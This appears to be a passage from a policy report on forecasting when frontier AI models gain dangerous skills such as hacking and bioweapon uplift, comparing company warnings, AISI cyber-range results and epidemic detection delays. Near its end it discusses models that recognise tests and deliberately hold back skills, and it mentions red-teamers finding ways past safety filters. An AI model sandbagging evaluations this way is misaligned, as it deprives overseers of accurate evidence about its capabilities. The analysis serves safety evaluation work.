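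The gap carries over to some dangerous skills more than others. Much office work fails because a colleague finds the result unsuitable, whereas an attack program succeeds if it gets into the system, and the model can check this itself and try again. Hacking therefore resembles the automatically graded tasks more closely than most work does. It resembles them less when someone is defending the network, because the attacker must then judge what the defenders can see and when to stop. AISI's suite covers only some of the skills a real attack needs, and AISI says its trend can't predict when AI will reach a given threshold or how it would perform against defended systems.

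The doubling time is therefore more reliable than the position of the danger threshold on the scale. Even if the tests overstate hacking ability by Naam's full factor of 33, the danger is only five doublings further off than it seems, provided the factor stays constant. That adds about two years at a doubling time of 4.7 months, 18 months at METR's latest figure of 3.6 months, and ten months at 2 months. Developers could narrow the uncertainty by testing models against networks with active defenders, which AISI has said it plans to add to its tests.

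## Experiments on predicting a skill before it appears

Every warning described so far starts when a model shows at least some of a skill. If a developer could use results from weaker models to predict when a skill will appear, it could start building safeguards before the alert. Several groups have tried to make such predictions, almost always for harmless skills such as school mathematics.

### The dispute over sudden gains

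Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave reasons to think a skill couldn't be predicted before it appeared. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. In dozens of cases, scores stayed near chance over a wide range of training compute and then rose sharply. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given one example. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. PaLM, a model of the same general type trained with about eight times the compute, later beat chance. Anyone who had accepted the developers' explanation would have wrongly ruled out the skill in larger models of that type.

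Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the jumps came from the scoring. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scores, one for matching an answer exactly and one for picking the right option. Exact matching has the same problem as a many-step attack, because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. When they counted wrong digits instead, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on exact matches.

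Partial credit and larger tests therefore reveal progress earlier, but they don't necessarily show when the skill will appear. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that the probability that models assigned to correct answers rose while their scores stayed flat, but this didn't let them predict when the scores would start to rise.

Some jumps also remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used continuous scores on two multiple-choice tests and still found that performance rose sharply only once pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text, fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random starting point and found that their results on addition fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure. *Emergent Capabilities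 Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that larger models gain skills earlier in training and more often, but still abruptly and at random times. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of score explains only some of the reported jumps.

If chance partly determines whether a model gains a skill, the fact that a few models lack it is only weak evidence that the next one will too. Suppose half of all training runs at a given size produce the skill. Three models of that size would all lack it one time in eight, and a fourth would still have a 50% chance of having it.

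### Forecasts from smaller models

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get information from models that score no better than chance. Fine-tuning a model on examples of a task lets it succeed at an earlier stage of development, and more examples move that point earlier still. They fine-tuned successive versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on different numbers of examples, x, and fitted the curve

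loss at which scores start to rise = A + b × (log x)^c

They then extended the curve back to the few examples that fit in a prompt. This gave the pretraining loss at which a model should start to succeed without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues checked the forecasts against larger models of the same family. On all four tasks, the forecast met the paper's standard for success, which was to be within 0.1 nats, the unit of loss. They measured how far ahead the method worked by leaving out the later versions of the small model. It worked ahead by a factor of 4.3 in compute on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 3.9 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The factor was only 2.3 on CoLA, a grammar test, and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

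However, the 0.1-nat standard for success is loose. In a forecast of how the LLaMA 2 models would do on a hard programming test, the paper equates 0.15 nats with growth from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters. At that rate, 0.1 nats is a factor of nearly three in size, so a forecast could count as a success even if its error was most of the distance being forecast. Many of the errors were much smaller than 0.1 nats, but Snell and colleagues had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check the programming forecast against.

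van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, looked much further ahead by giving small models hints. They showed a model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model that had seen the solution influence each word of the answer. A larger hint raises accuracy in much the same way as more compute does, so they could fit one curve to both and read off the accuracy of a large model with no hint.

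One experiment used hints to predict scores on GSM8K from models trained with at most 10^20 arithmetic operations, which almost never solved a problem unaided. The prediction for a model with 1,000 times the compute was within three percentage points of its actual score of 25.9%. A curve fitted only to the unaided scores gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several model families and three tests, using hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

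Chance differences between training runs also affect the predictions. The average error on GSM8K was 3.3 points with several training runs at most model sizes, but 10.2 with only the original run at each size. The method also needs a worked solution to every problem. For attacks on simulated networks, the people who built the network can supply one. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish, but they haven't tried it on dangerous skills.

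Converting these distances into months requires a growth rate for compute. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 estimate by Sevilla and colleagues that the compute used in large training runs doubles about every nine months. That figure excludes gains from better methods, so the last column assumes, for illustration, that effective compute doubles every four months.

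| Forecast | Distance ahead in compute | Months, doubling every 9 | Months, doubling every 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues, CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 8 | 4 |
| Snell and colleagues, CoLA | 2.3 times | 11 | 5 |
| Snell and colleagues, GSM8K | 3.9 times | 18 | 8 |
| Snell and colleagues, MMLU | 4.3 times | 19 | 8 |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, GSM8K | 1,000 times | 90 | 40 |

A developer could not count on the seven years of warning in the last row, because all the models in that test shared one training recipe, and no company will keep its recipe unchanged for seven years. The forecast model also used less compute than GPT-3, which dates from 2020. More realistically, a developer could train a set of small models before a large run and use them to forecast what the run will produce. If the run takes three months, the developer would learn of the skill three months earlier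 than from a test at the end, and could still delay the run.

Other evidence suggests caution about long extrapolations. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites 2025 research in which only a minority of scaling laws for task performance extrapolated reliably.

A more modest use of hints in routine testing is to show which of two models is closer to a skill when both nearly always fail. van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven models that solved between 0.06% and 0.81% of problems from a mathematics competition. One hinted attempt per problem ranked them about as accurately as five attempts without hints.

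### Warning signs inside a training run

A developer can also look for the precursor inside the model. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 very small language models and tracked when each learned to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. An internal component that attends to the previous word always formed first, and its timing predicted when the skill would appear. The median warning was about 15% of the training run. The training loss predicted the order in which the models would learn the skill equally well, but gave only a twentieth of the warning.

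Across 80 runs, the internal signal appeared a median of 84% of the way through the time the skill took to emerge. If the same fraction held for a large model that gained a skill on day 60 of training, the signal would come on day 51, leaving nine days to pause the run.

Howe also designed an artificial language to make the method fail. The component was useful in that language for other reasons, and it formed in all ten models that had no way of learning the skill, raising a false alarm in each. The false alarms disappeared when the method also required an early improvement in behaviour. The component was necessary for the skill but not sufficient, so even a precursor that always comes first can raise false alarms. The method also requires knowing the skill's internal mechanism in advance, which Howe did for one simple skill in small models.

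### Forecasts from other test scores

Outsiders rarely have access to a company's small models or training runs, but they can see published test scores. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected the scores of 77 models on common tests and found that one factor, roughly general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three factors together explained about 97%. They used these factors to predict performance on other tasks, including several that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent.

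For most of these tasks, the researchers fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and checked them on 30 stronger ones. They published the curves in May 2024, then tested them on 20 models released later, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. They found the predictions held up well. On tests of AI agents, they predicted GPT-4's performance from models weaker than GPT-3.5.

This method doesn't predict when a skill will appear, because it needs the new model's scores on the common tests before it can predict anything else. Pimpale and colleagues note that it can't make forecasts for a new family of models until someone has tested a few models in it. It can still show how much general ability a skill is likely to require, which helps a developer choose an alert threshold.

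It also needs fairly complete data. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tested it on a table of public scores with 77% of the entries missing, and another method that used every available score made smaller errors. When earlier scores from the same model's training are available, a neural network can predict more accurately than a standard S-curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports an average error of 2 percentage points on 66 tasks, compared with 3.6 for S-curves. That advantage may shrink for a skill whose scores have stayed at zero, because the network learns partly from how scores have changed.

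Pimpale and colleagues forecast when models would reach a given test score. They fitted a straight line to the general ability of the best models over time, then an S-curve relating general ability to the score on each test. They compared this method with five others by withholding the later results of 38 models and forecasting them. The typical error was 8 percentage points for the best method and 20 for the worst. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the comparison gives little evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead.

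An 8-point error throws a forecast off by far more time at the bottom of the S-curve than in the middle. The bottom is where the skill is just starting to appear, which is when a developer most needs the forecast. On METR's curve with a slope, β, of 1, the step from 50% to 58% is about half a doubling, or two months at a doubling time (T) of 4.7 months. The step from 2% to 10% is 2.4 doublings, or more than 11 months.

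The paper's forecasts had wide ranges. In February 2025, it predicted that the best systems would reach 90% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, in December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. A developer that planned for the early end of the interval would have had 14 months to prepare instead of 22. The interval for expert-level performance on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, was too wide to use for scheduling, running from August 2025 to May 2033.

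### From a small sample to millions of users

Some dangers appear because more people use a model, even if the model hasn't changed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely a model is to give harmful answers when it is asked more questions than can be tested. They measured each question's probability of producing a harmful answer, which is usually small but above zero, rather than recording whether it produced one. The questions with the highest probabilities account for much of the risk.

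Jones and colleagues found that if p is the highest probability among a set of questions, −ln p shrinks by roughly the same factor with each tenfold increase in the number of questions. For illustration, if p is 0.1% among 100 questions and 0.5% among 1,000, then −ln p falls from 6.9 to 5.3, a factor of 0.77. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.1, so the highest probability among 100,000 questions should be about 4%.

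They tested this with requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk across 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. The longest extrapolation they tested was a factor of 1,000, while large services handle billions of questions a day. They also assumed that users would ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, but a determined attacker would ask different ones.

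A developer can use the method to learn before release that a safeguard will fail in wide use, but can't use it to predict when a model will gain a skill it doesn't yet have. The method is also harder to apply to long attacks. A computer can directly calculate the probability of a short, fixed answer, but testers would have to estimate the probability of a 32-step attack from repeated attempts.

### Gains without retraining

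All these forecasts assume a certain level of elicitation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) expressed the benefit of better tools, prompts and similar methods as the increase in training compute that would have the same effect. Most of the methods it reviewed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. If effective compute doubles every four months, a fivefold increase takes about nine months and a twentyfold increase about 17.

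Most of these methods therefore added more than the 4.3-fold distance over which Snell and colleagues could forecast. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but one such method could give a model a skill before the forecast date. Fine-tuning is the clearest case, because Snell and colleagues forecast when models will succeed with only a prompt by observing weaker models that already succeed after fine-tuning. Anyone who can fine-tune one of those weaker models can already obtain the skill, so the forecast would come too late for a dangerous skill in an open-weight model.

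Newer measurements show effects of a similar size. Pimpale and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a software engineering test, with simple tools, while the best public system using the same model solved 62%. On METR's curve with β at 1, that is a gain of 1.7 doublings, close to the 1.8 that Lyptus Research got from a larger token budget in 2026. The difference moved the paper's forecast of when models would reach 90% by almost two years, from January 2028 without strong elicitation to March 2026 with it.

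A developer should therefore forecast the best result that anyone could get from a model, not the average. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) does this by estimating the upper limit of what models reach after further training, for a given amount of pretraining compute.

### A human forecast and its correction

People can consider evidence that a fitted curve leaves out, but their forecasts can be just as fragile. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that time horizons would grow from five hours to 24 during 2026. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra gave the 20th and 80th percentiles as about 15 and 40 hours. After METR's February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the prediction to over 100 hours.

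If the forecast period is 12 months, growth from five hours to 24 implies a doubling time of 5.3 months, and growth from five hours to 100 implies 2.8 months. For the example developer, with a four-doubling buffer and 13 months of delay, the slower growth gives eight months of usable warning. With the faster growth, the safeguards arrive almost two months late. The forecast changed from 24 hours to 100 in only a few weeks.

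Cotra had evidence beyond the headline estimate. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once, and AI agents had finished some well-specified projects that would take people weeks or months. Cotra also argued that a month-long project can often be split into shorter tasks for several workers, while a one-hour task usually can't. If that is right, AI systems that can manage each other's work might quickly move from week-long tasks to much longer ones.

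The correction may have gone too far. According to Faisal's account of METR's November update, GPT-6 Astra finishes tasks about a work week long, or roughly 40 hours. That is the top of Cotra's original range and well below 100 hours. But the November tasks are more open-ended than the ones Cotra had in mind, so the result doesn't show which forecast was closer.

### How much time a forecast adds

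A forecast lengthens the usable warning only if the developer acts on it before any test reaches the alert threshold. Suppose the distances found by Snell and colleagues also held for a dangerous skill, and effective compute doubles every four months. The developer could then start its safeguards between 3.7 and 8.4 months earlier. With T at 4.7 months, usable warning in the example would rise from 5.8 months to between 9.5 and 14.2. With T at 2 months, it would rise from −5 months to between −1.3 and 3.4, so the plan would still fail in some cases.

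These estimates of extra warning time are optimistic because they leave out the time needed to run the forecasting experiments. A fivefold improvement from better tools would also cancel even the longest gain in warning. None of the experiments predicted when a dangerous skill would appear in a leading model. A developer can reasonably hope for a few extra months of warning if testers can break the skill into examples with known solutions, but shouldn't count on any extra time for other skills.

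The developer can still use an uncertain forecast if it treats early and late dates differently. If the earliest forecast date falls before safeguards could be ready, the developer should start building them and test more often. A late date is a poor reason to test less, because better tools could make the skill appear a year earlier without a new model.

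## How long past warnings lasted at AI companies

Since early 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have each announced that their models were close to gaining a dangerous skill and, within months, released a model that might have it. We can use the companies' own dated documents to measure how long each warning lasted and check whether the safeguards were ready by the release.

### OpenAI and biological weapons

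OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines a High and a Critical level for each dangerous skill. In biology, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The first public warning that this level was close came on 25 February 2025, in OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the safety report for a tool that researches questions on the web. OpenAI rated the tool only Medium, but said its models were "on the cusp" of High and expected them to reach it "in the near future".

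In April, OpenAI placed its next models, o3 and o4-mini, below High in every category. It renewed the warning on 18 June in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs for its user. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company treated the agent as High although it had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached that level. The release came 4.7 months after the February warning and one month after the June one.

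The decision did not follow a sudden jump in scores. On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, the agent did no better than earlier models. On a set of laboratory protocols with deliberate errors, it did better than all of them but worse than the median expert. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that depend on searching the literature. The agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3.

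OpenAI explained that each recent gain might look minor, but that several together could carry a model over the threshold. A developer who compares each model only with its predecessor can miss the combined effect. For instance, four successive gains of 20% more than double a skill.

SecureBio's work also shows that a single round of tests can mislead. Partway through testing, the agent stopped running long chains of searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. It scored below o3 on the questions SecureBio asked during that period, so a tester who had seen only those results would have concluded that the danger had decreased.

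At launch, one automatic monitor picked out conversations about biology, and a slower one determined whether to block the answer. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the slower monitor caught 84% of the harmful content, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. "Ready" therefore means the safeguards were running, with known gaps and some disruption to legitimate users.

The safeguards were ready because OpenAI had started work before the February warning. The company had been working on biological and chemical risks for more than a year, so it began at least seven months before the warning. It had also run early versions of the safeguards on o3, a model below the High threshold, and used what it learned to fix problems in its human review. If the work needed a year and OpenAI had begun on the day of the warning, the safeguards would have been more than seven months late.

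### Anthropic and the ASL-3 protections

Anthropic's policy sorts its protections into AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, makes it harder to steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or to get the model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under the weaker ASL-2 protections, it saw "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards".

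In a controlled trial that provided part of the evidence, participants had 12 hours over two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and some with a version of the model that had no safeguards. Those with the model scored about 2.1 times as high. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a factor of up to 2.8 kept the risk acceptable and that a factor of five would mean significant additional risk. The measured factor could therefore grow by only a third before the trial no longer supported a claim of safety. However, every plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

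After that launch, Anthropic decided to protect its next most advanced model at the higher level whether or not the model turned out to need it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted to be ready before the protections became necessary and expected to need practice. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) dates the announcement to 22 May 2025, about three months after the warning. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as the first model under ASL-3 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

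The new protections included filters that check requests and answers as they pass, at first only for biological weapons. Before the launch, Anthropic had paid outsiders to try to break the filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This and other testing revealed a small number of potentially effective ways past the filters, and the company found fixes for them. Anthropic also counted more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

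Anthropic had still not established that Opus 4 needed these protections, and said it might remove them if further tests showed that it didn't. It added that judging a model takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. The testing time, E, in the calculation of usable warning therefore grows when the least time is left. If E rose from one month to three in the earlier example, usable warning at a doubling time of 4.7 months would fall from 5.8 months to 3.8.

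### OpenAI and hacking

In July 2025, OpenAI's models were still far below the company's High capability level in hacking. OpenAI had built a small simulated network of an online retailer, and ChatGPT agent, o3 and o4-mini all failed to steal its data, even with a rough plan of the attack. They succeeded reliably when given part of the attack code.

Scores on capture-the-flag challenges then rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. On 19 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* (2025) rated that model below High but predicted that models would cross the threshold "in the near future". Three weeks later, on 10 December, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) said the company was planning as though each new model could reach High.

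The warning ended when GPT-5.3-Codex was released on 5 February 2026. The release came 2.6 months after the November statement and 1.9 months after the December one, which journalists and later writers could easily mistake for the start of the warning. It came less than seven months after the failures on the retailer's network.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests, one for each skill the company had found in past attacks that did severe harm: finding advanced exploits, automating a whole attack, and working consistently. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the threshold on all three. When the company's judgement changed with this model, its score only matched that of its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on capture-the-flag challenges, the test whose scores had climbed most steeply before the warning.

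OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it wasn't consistent enough. The two models scored 87% and 90% on the consistency test, which asks models to break into web applications. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 percentage points, more than the 3-point difference itself. OpenAI also based its decision on the simulated networks and other evidence, but if consistency was the deciding factor, chance could have shifted the end of the warning by one release.

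When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, it activated its safeguards for High hacking skill, including monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced functions. Its public statements about the model differed. According to Fortune (2026), chief executive Sam Altman called it the first model that "hits" High, while the company wrote in its announcement that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could fully automate attacks.

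### Precautions and measured crossings

The difference between those two statements affects what the dates mean. In a measured crossing, the developer concludes that the model has the dangerous skill, while in a precautionary trigger it acts because it can't rule the skill out. OpenAI calls the limits on its three hacking tests "canary thresholds". A model must pass all of them to count as High, but passing them doesn't prove that it is High, because the simulated networks have no defenders and are tidier than real ones.

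A precautionary trigger is therefore closer to the alert threshold, Ca, than to the danger threshold, C*. ChatGPT agent, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex all set off precautionary triggers, so the interval before each launch ran from a stated warning to a firmer alert, and the danger may have come later.

OpenAI's next hacking threshold, Critical, is the only case with both kinds of date. A model meets it if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, met the threshold. The tests had taken place over the previous few days, and the company had reached its conclusion the night before. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated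 that GPT-6 Astra did meet it.

Both statements concern the same model, so the 27 days between them are not lead time in the usual sense. Development may have continued in between, but much of the delay was probably spent testing and judging the model. The gap is close to the one month of testing time in the earlier example.

When the trigger came, OpenAI was still putting stricter controls in place, and it paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet them. The delay hardly mattered for the public, since the model was not on sale and OpenAI planned to limit its most advanced hacking functions to a group of testers at first. It mattered more for risks inside the company, because the model had the skill, or something near it, before the controls were fully ready.

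### The intervals compared

The table measures the time from the first public warning to the release or announcement that ended the warning period. OpenAI gave no separate early warning for the Critical level in these documents, so the last row starts with the first model OpenAI treated as High.

| Company and threshold | Warning | Trigger or crossing | Gap (months) | Safeguards ready? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
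| OpenAI, biology, High | 25 February 2025 | 17 July 2025 (precaution) | 4.7 | Yes, after more than a year of work |
| Anthropic, weapons, ASL-3 | February 2025 | 22 May 2025 (precaution) | about 3 | Yes, after trials on the previous model |
| OpenAI, hacking, High | 19 November 2025 | 5 February 2026 (precaution) | 2.6 | Yes |
| OpenAI, hacking, Critical | 5 February 2026 | 7 August 2026 (not ruled out) | 6.0 | Not for all internal work |
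| OpenAI, hacking, Critical | 5 February 2026 | 3 September 2026 (measured) | 6.9 | Stronger protections at release |

The illustrative developer from earlier needs seven months to test and respond. If it had started work on the date of each warning, it would have missed all of these dates, by more than four months for High hacking skill and by a few days for the measured Critical crossing. The companies did better because their preparations were already at a late stage when they announced the warnings.

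The 2.6-month gap for High hacking skill also gives a rough estimate of the safety buffer the warning provided. In that time, a skill grows by a factor of about 1.5 if it doubles every 4.7 months, or about 2.5 if it doubles every 2 months. Seven months of testing and response would have required a buffer of 2.8 at the slower rate and 11 at the faster one.

Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that models had reached some of its alert thresholds. An alert marks only the start of a warning period, so it can't go in a table of completed intervals. Leaving out warnings that are still running makes the average warning look too short, just as studying only marriages that have ended would underestimate how long marriages last.

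Other errors make the measured warning times too short in some ways and too long in others. The companies knew their results before they published them, so their own staff had a longer warning than governments or hospitals did. They also had the new models before they released them, which makes the true warning shorter. None of the warnings gave a date or a numerical probability. "The near future" could have meant two months or twelve, so the record isn't enough to judge whether the companies forecast well.

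The companies also wrote their own thresholds and decided when they had reached them. OpenAI's wording changed between December 2025, when it described High hacking skill partly as the ability to exploit unknown flaws in "well-defended systems", and February 2026, when one of the criteria was automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". A company under commercial pressure could use such judgements to delay declaring that it had reached a threshold. In these cases the companies made the declaration early, at some disadvantage to themselves, but four thresholds at two companies are too few to establish a habit.

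### What the UK's step counts had warned of

The UK AI Security Institute sells no models, and its tests on simulated networks provide a record that doesn't depend on a company's judgement. In The Last Ones, the 32-step company network, the model must explore the network, steal passwords, move between machines and reverse-engineer software to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation (2026)* describes how the steps are grouped into nine milestones, so testers can record progress even when an attempt fails.

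Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 16 steps over ten attempts and never finished the attack. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, averaged 22 steps and finished three times in ten. About two months separated a model that averaged half the steps from one that sometimes completed the whole attack.

A model that averages 16 of 32 steps may already complete the whole task in some attempts. If all steps were equally hard and independent, it would do so in 22% of attempts, and halving its error rate per step would raise its average to 22 steps.

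The steps were probably not equally hard, though. Opus 4.6 failed ten times in a row, which a model with a 22% chance of finishing would do only about 9% of the time. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven incomplete runs averaged about 18, barely more than Opus 4.6. This would fit a hard stretch near the middle that Mythos Preview sometimes got through, after which it could do the rest. But the average isn't enough to confirm this, because the seven runs may have ended at very different points.

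On either reading, the 16 steps were a warning that the next improvement might be enough to complete the attack. They gave no reason to expect that the remaining half would take months. Testers could have made the warning more precise by publishing where each attempt stopped and by testing the later steps separately.

The counts were much weaker evidence about attacks on real companies, because the test network had no defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it started with access to the network. The AI Security Institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own.

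### A second network, one month later

The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete the institute's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which was built around the technology that runs industrial equipment. But the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts, so the failure is weak evidence of how skilled it was with industrial systems.

That negative result lasted about a month. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in development, and found that it completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* places AISI's report a month after the launch.

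The rise from three completions to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement. A model with a constant success rate of 45% would score three or fewer about 27% of the time, and six or more about 26% of the time. The result on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence. If the first version had matched the second's 30% success rate, it would have failed all ten attempts only 3% of the time, assuming the institute gave it that many.

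If a government had set its alert at the first completion of The Last Ones and its danger threshold at the first completion of Cooling Tower, it would have had about one month of lead time. If it had tested only when a company announced a new model, it would have missed the crossing of the danger threshold.

### When tests can no longer rule a skill out

Companies often use tests to rule out a dangerous skill. The tasks are easier than the dangerous activity, so a model that fails them is very unlikely to be dangerous, but one that passes may or may not be. For one of its virology tests, a 13-part exercise in obtaining a pathogen, Anthropic set thresholds of 50% for ruling the danger out and 80% for ruling it in. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7%, between the two thresholds, so the result was inconclusive.

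Such a middle zone can last for months. If a score followed METR's success curve with a slope (β) of 1, it would take two doublings to rise from 50% to 80%. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the test would be inconclusive for more than nine months. Nobody has measured a doubling time for this skill, so the real period could be much shorter or longer.

Easy tests also become less useful as models improve. By the time Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had stopped relying on a public set of biology questions to rule anything out, because models did too well on it. The same thing has been happening to its threshold for AI research, which a model reaches if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company or otherwise greatly speed up AI progress.

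In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored clearly below Anthropic's limits on the tests for that threshold. It solved 23% of a set of hard programming problems, against a limit of 50%. The margin was narrower on a data-cleaning task, where it succeeded in four of 30 attempts, or 13%, against a limit of 20%. A year later, in February 2026, Anthropic said that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder.

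METR's measurements suggest why. Anthropic had aimed its tests at work that takes a person two to eight hours, and METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, though uncertain, was 12 hours. A model at that level would pass many of the older tests, which would remove the evidence that it couldn't replace a researcher without showing that it could.

The developer then has to write harder tests, rely on its staff's opinions, or assume that the model has crossed the threshold. Harder tests take time, and outsiders can't easily check opinions. Assuming the model has crossed is the safest choice if the safeguards already exist, as they did for Claude Opus 4. Without safeguards, the company has to halt work over a danger it can't demonstrate, which is a much harder decision to make and defend.

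Low scores are also becoming less reassuring because AI models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. A model that suspects this may hold back a skill or behave more carefully than it would in ordinary use.

A failed test is weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill if the model might deliberately hold back. Suppose testers think a model is equally likely to have the skill or lack it, and their test detects the skill 90% of the time when the model tries its best. A model without the skill always fails. After a failed test, the chance that the model has the skill drops from 50% to 9%. If a model with the skill would recognise the test and hold back 30% of the time, the chance drops only to 27%.

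A high score is still good evidence of a dangerous skill, because a model can't complete an attack that it doesn't know how to carry out. Holding back makes only low scores unreliable, and those are the results that would let a developer postpone its safeguards. Repeating the same test doesn't help if the model recognises it every time. Testers can do more by making the test harder to tell apart from real work, or by training the model on the task so that holding back is harder.

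## How far an epidemic spreads before surveillance detects it

Epidemiologists have longer experience than AI companies with warning systems for dangers that grow quickly. Early in an outbreak, infections double at roughly regular intervals, and they keep doubling while patients develop symptoms, get tested and wait for results. Dividing a delay by the doubling time, T, gives the number of doublings that happen during it, whether T is three days for a virus or 4.7 months for a hacking skill.

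### From infection to alarm

From 13 March 2020, the UK asked people with COVID-19 symptoms to isolate at home, and tested them only if they later needed hospital care. A case therefore entered the statistics only after the patient had developed symptoms, become seriously ill and received a test result. In *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021) estimated how long the first two steps took, and found that confirmed cases in Europe doubled every three days on average before restrictions slowed the spread. For illustration, the table assumes that the laboratory took one more day to return a result.

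| Step | Days | Doublings at T = 3 days | Growth in infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection to symptoms | 4.9 | 1.6 | 3.1-fold |
| Symptoms to hospital (UK) | 5.1 | 1.7 | 3.3-fold |
| Laboratory result (illustrative) | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3-fold |
| Total | 11 | 3.7 | 12.7-fold |

In the UK, confirmed cases kept growing at the same rate for about nine days after the advice to isolate, rising roughly eightfold. During that time, nobody could tell from the case counts whether the advice was working.

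Most early studies estimated T at five to seven days. If T is six days, an outbreak grows less than fourfold during the same 11-day delay. Planners who relied on those studies would have expected an outbreak less than a third of its real size, even if they had known every delay exactly.

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics*, give a formula for the average number of cases, C, by the time a system detects an outbreak:

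C ≈ d × R0^g / p

Here d is the number of detected cases that triggers the alarm, and p is the chance that the system picks up any one infected person. R0 is the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune and there are no controls. The delay, g, counts how many rounds of new infections happen between a person's infection and its detection. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum of doublings:

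log2 C ≈ log2 d + g × log2 R0 + log2(1/p)

Suppose an alarm requires ten detected cases, surveillance detects 5% of infections, R0 is 2.5 and the delay is two rounds of transmission. The outbreak reaches 1,250 infections, or 10.3 doublings from the first, by the time the alarm is raised. The ten-case threshold accounts for 3.3 of these doublings, the delay for 2.6 and the missed infections for 4.3. Detecting twice the share of infections would save one doubling, and cutting the delay by one round would save 1.3.

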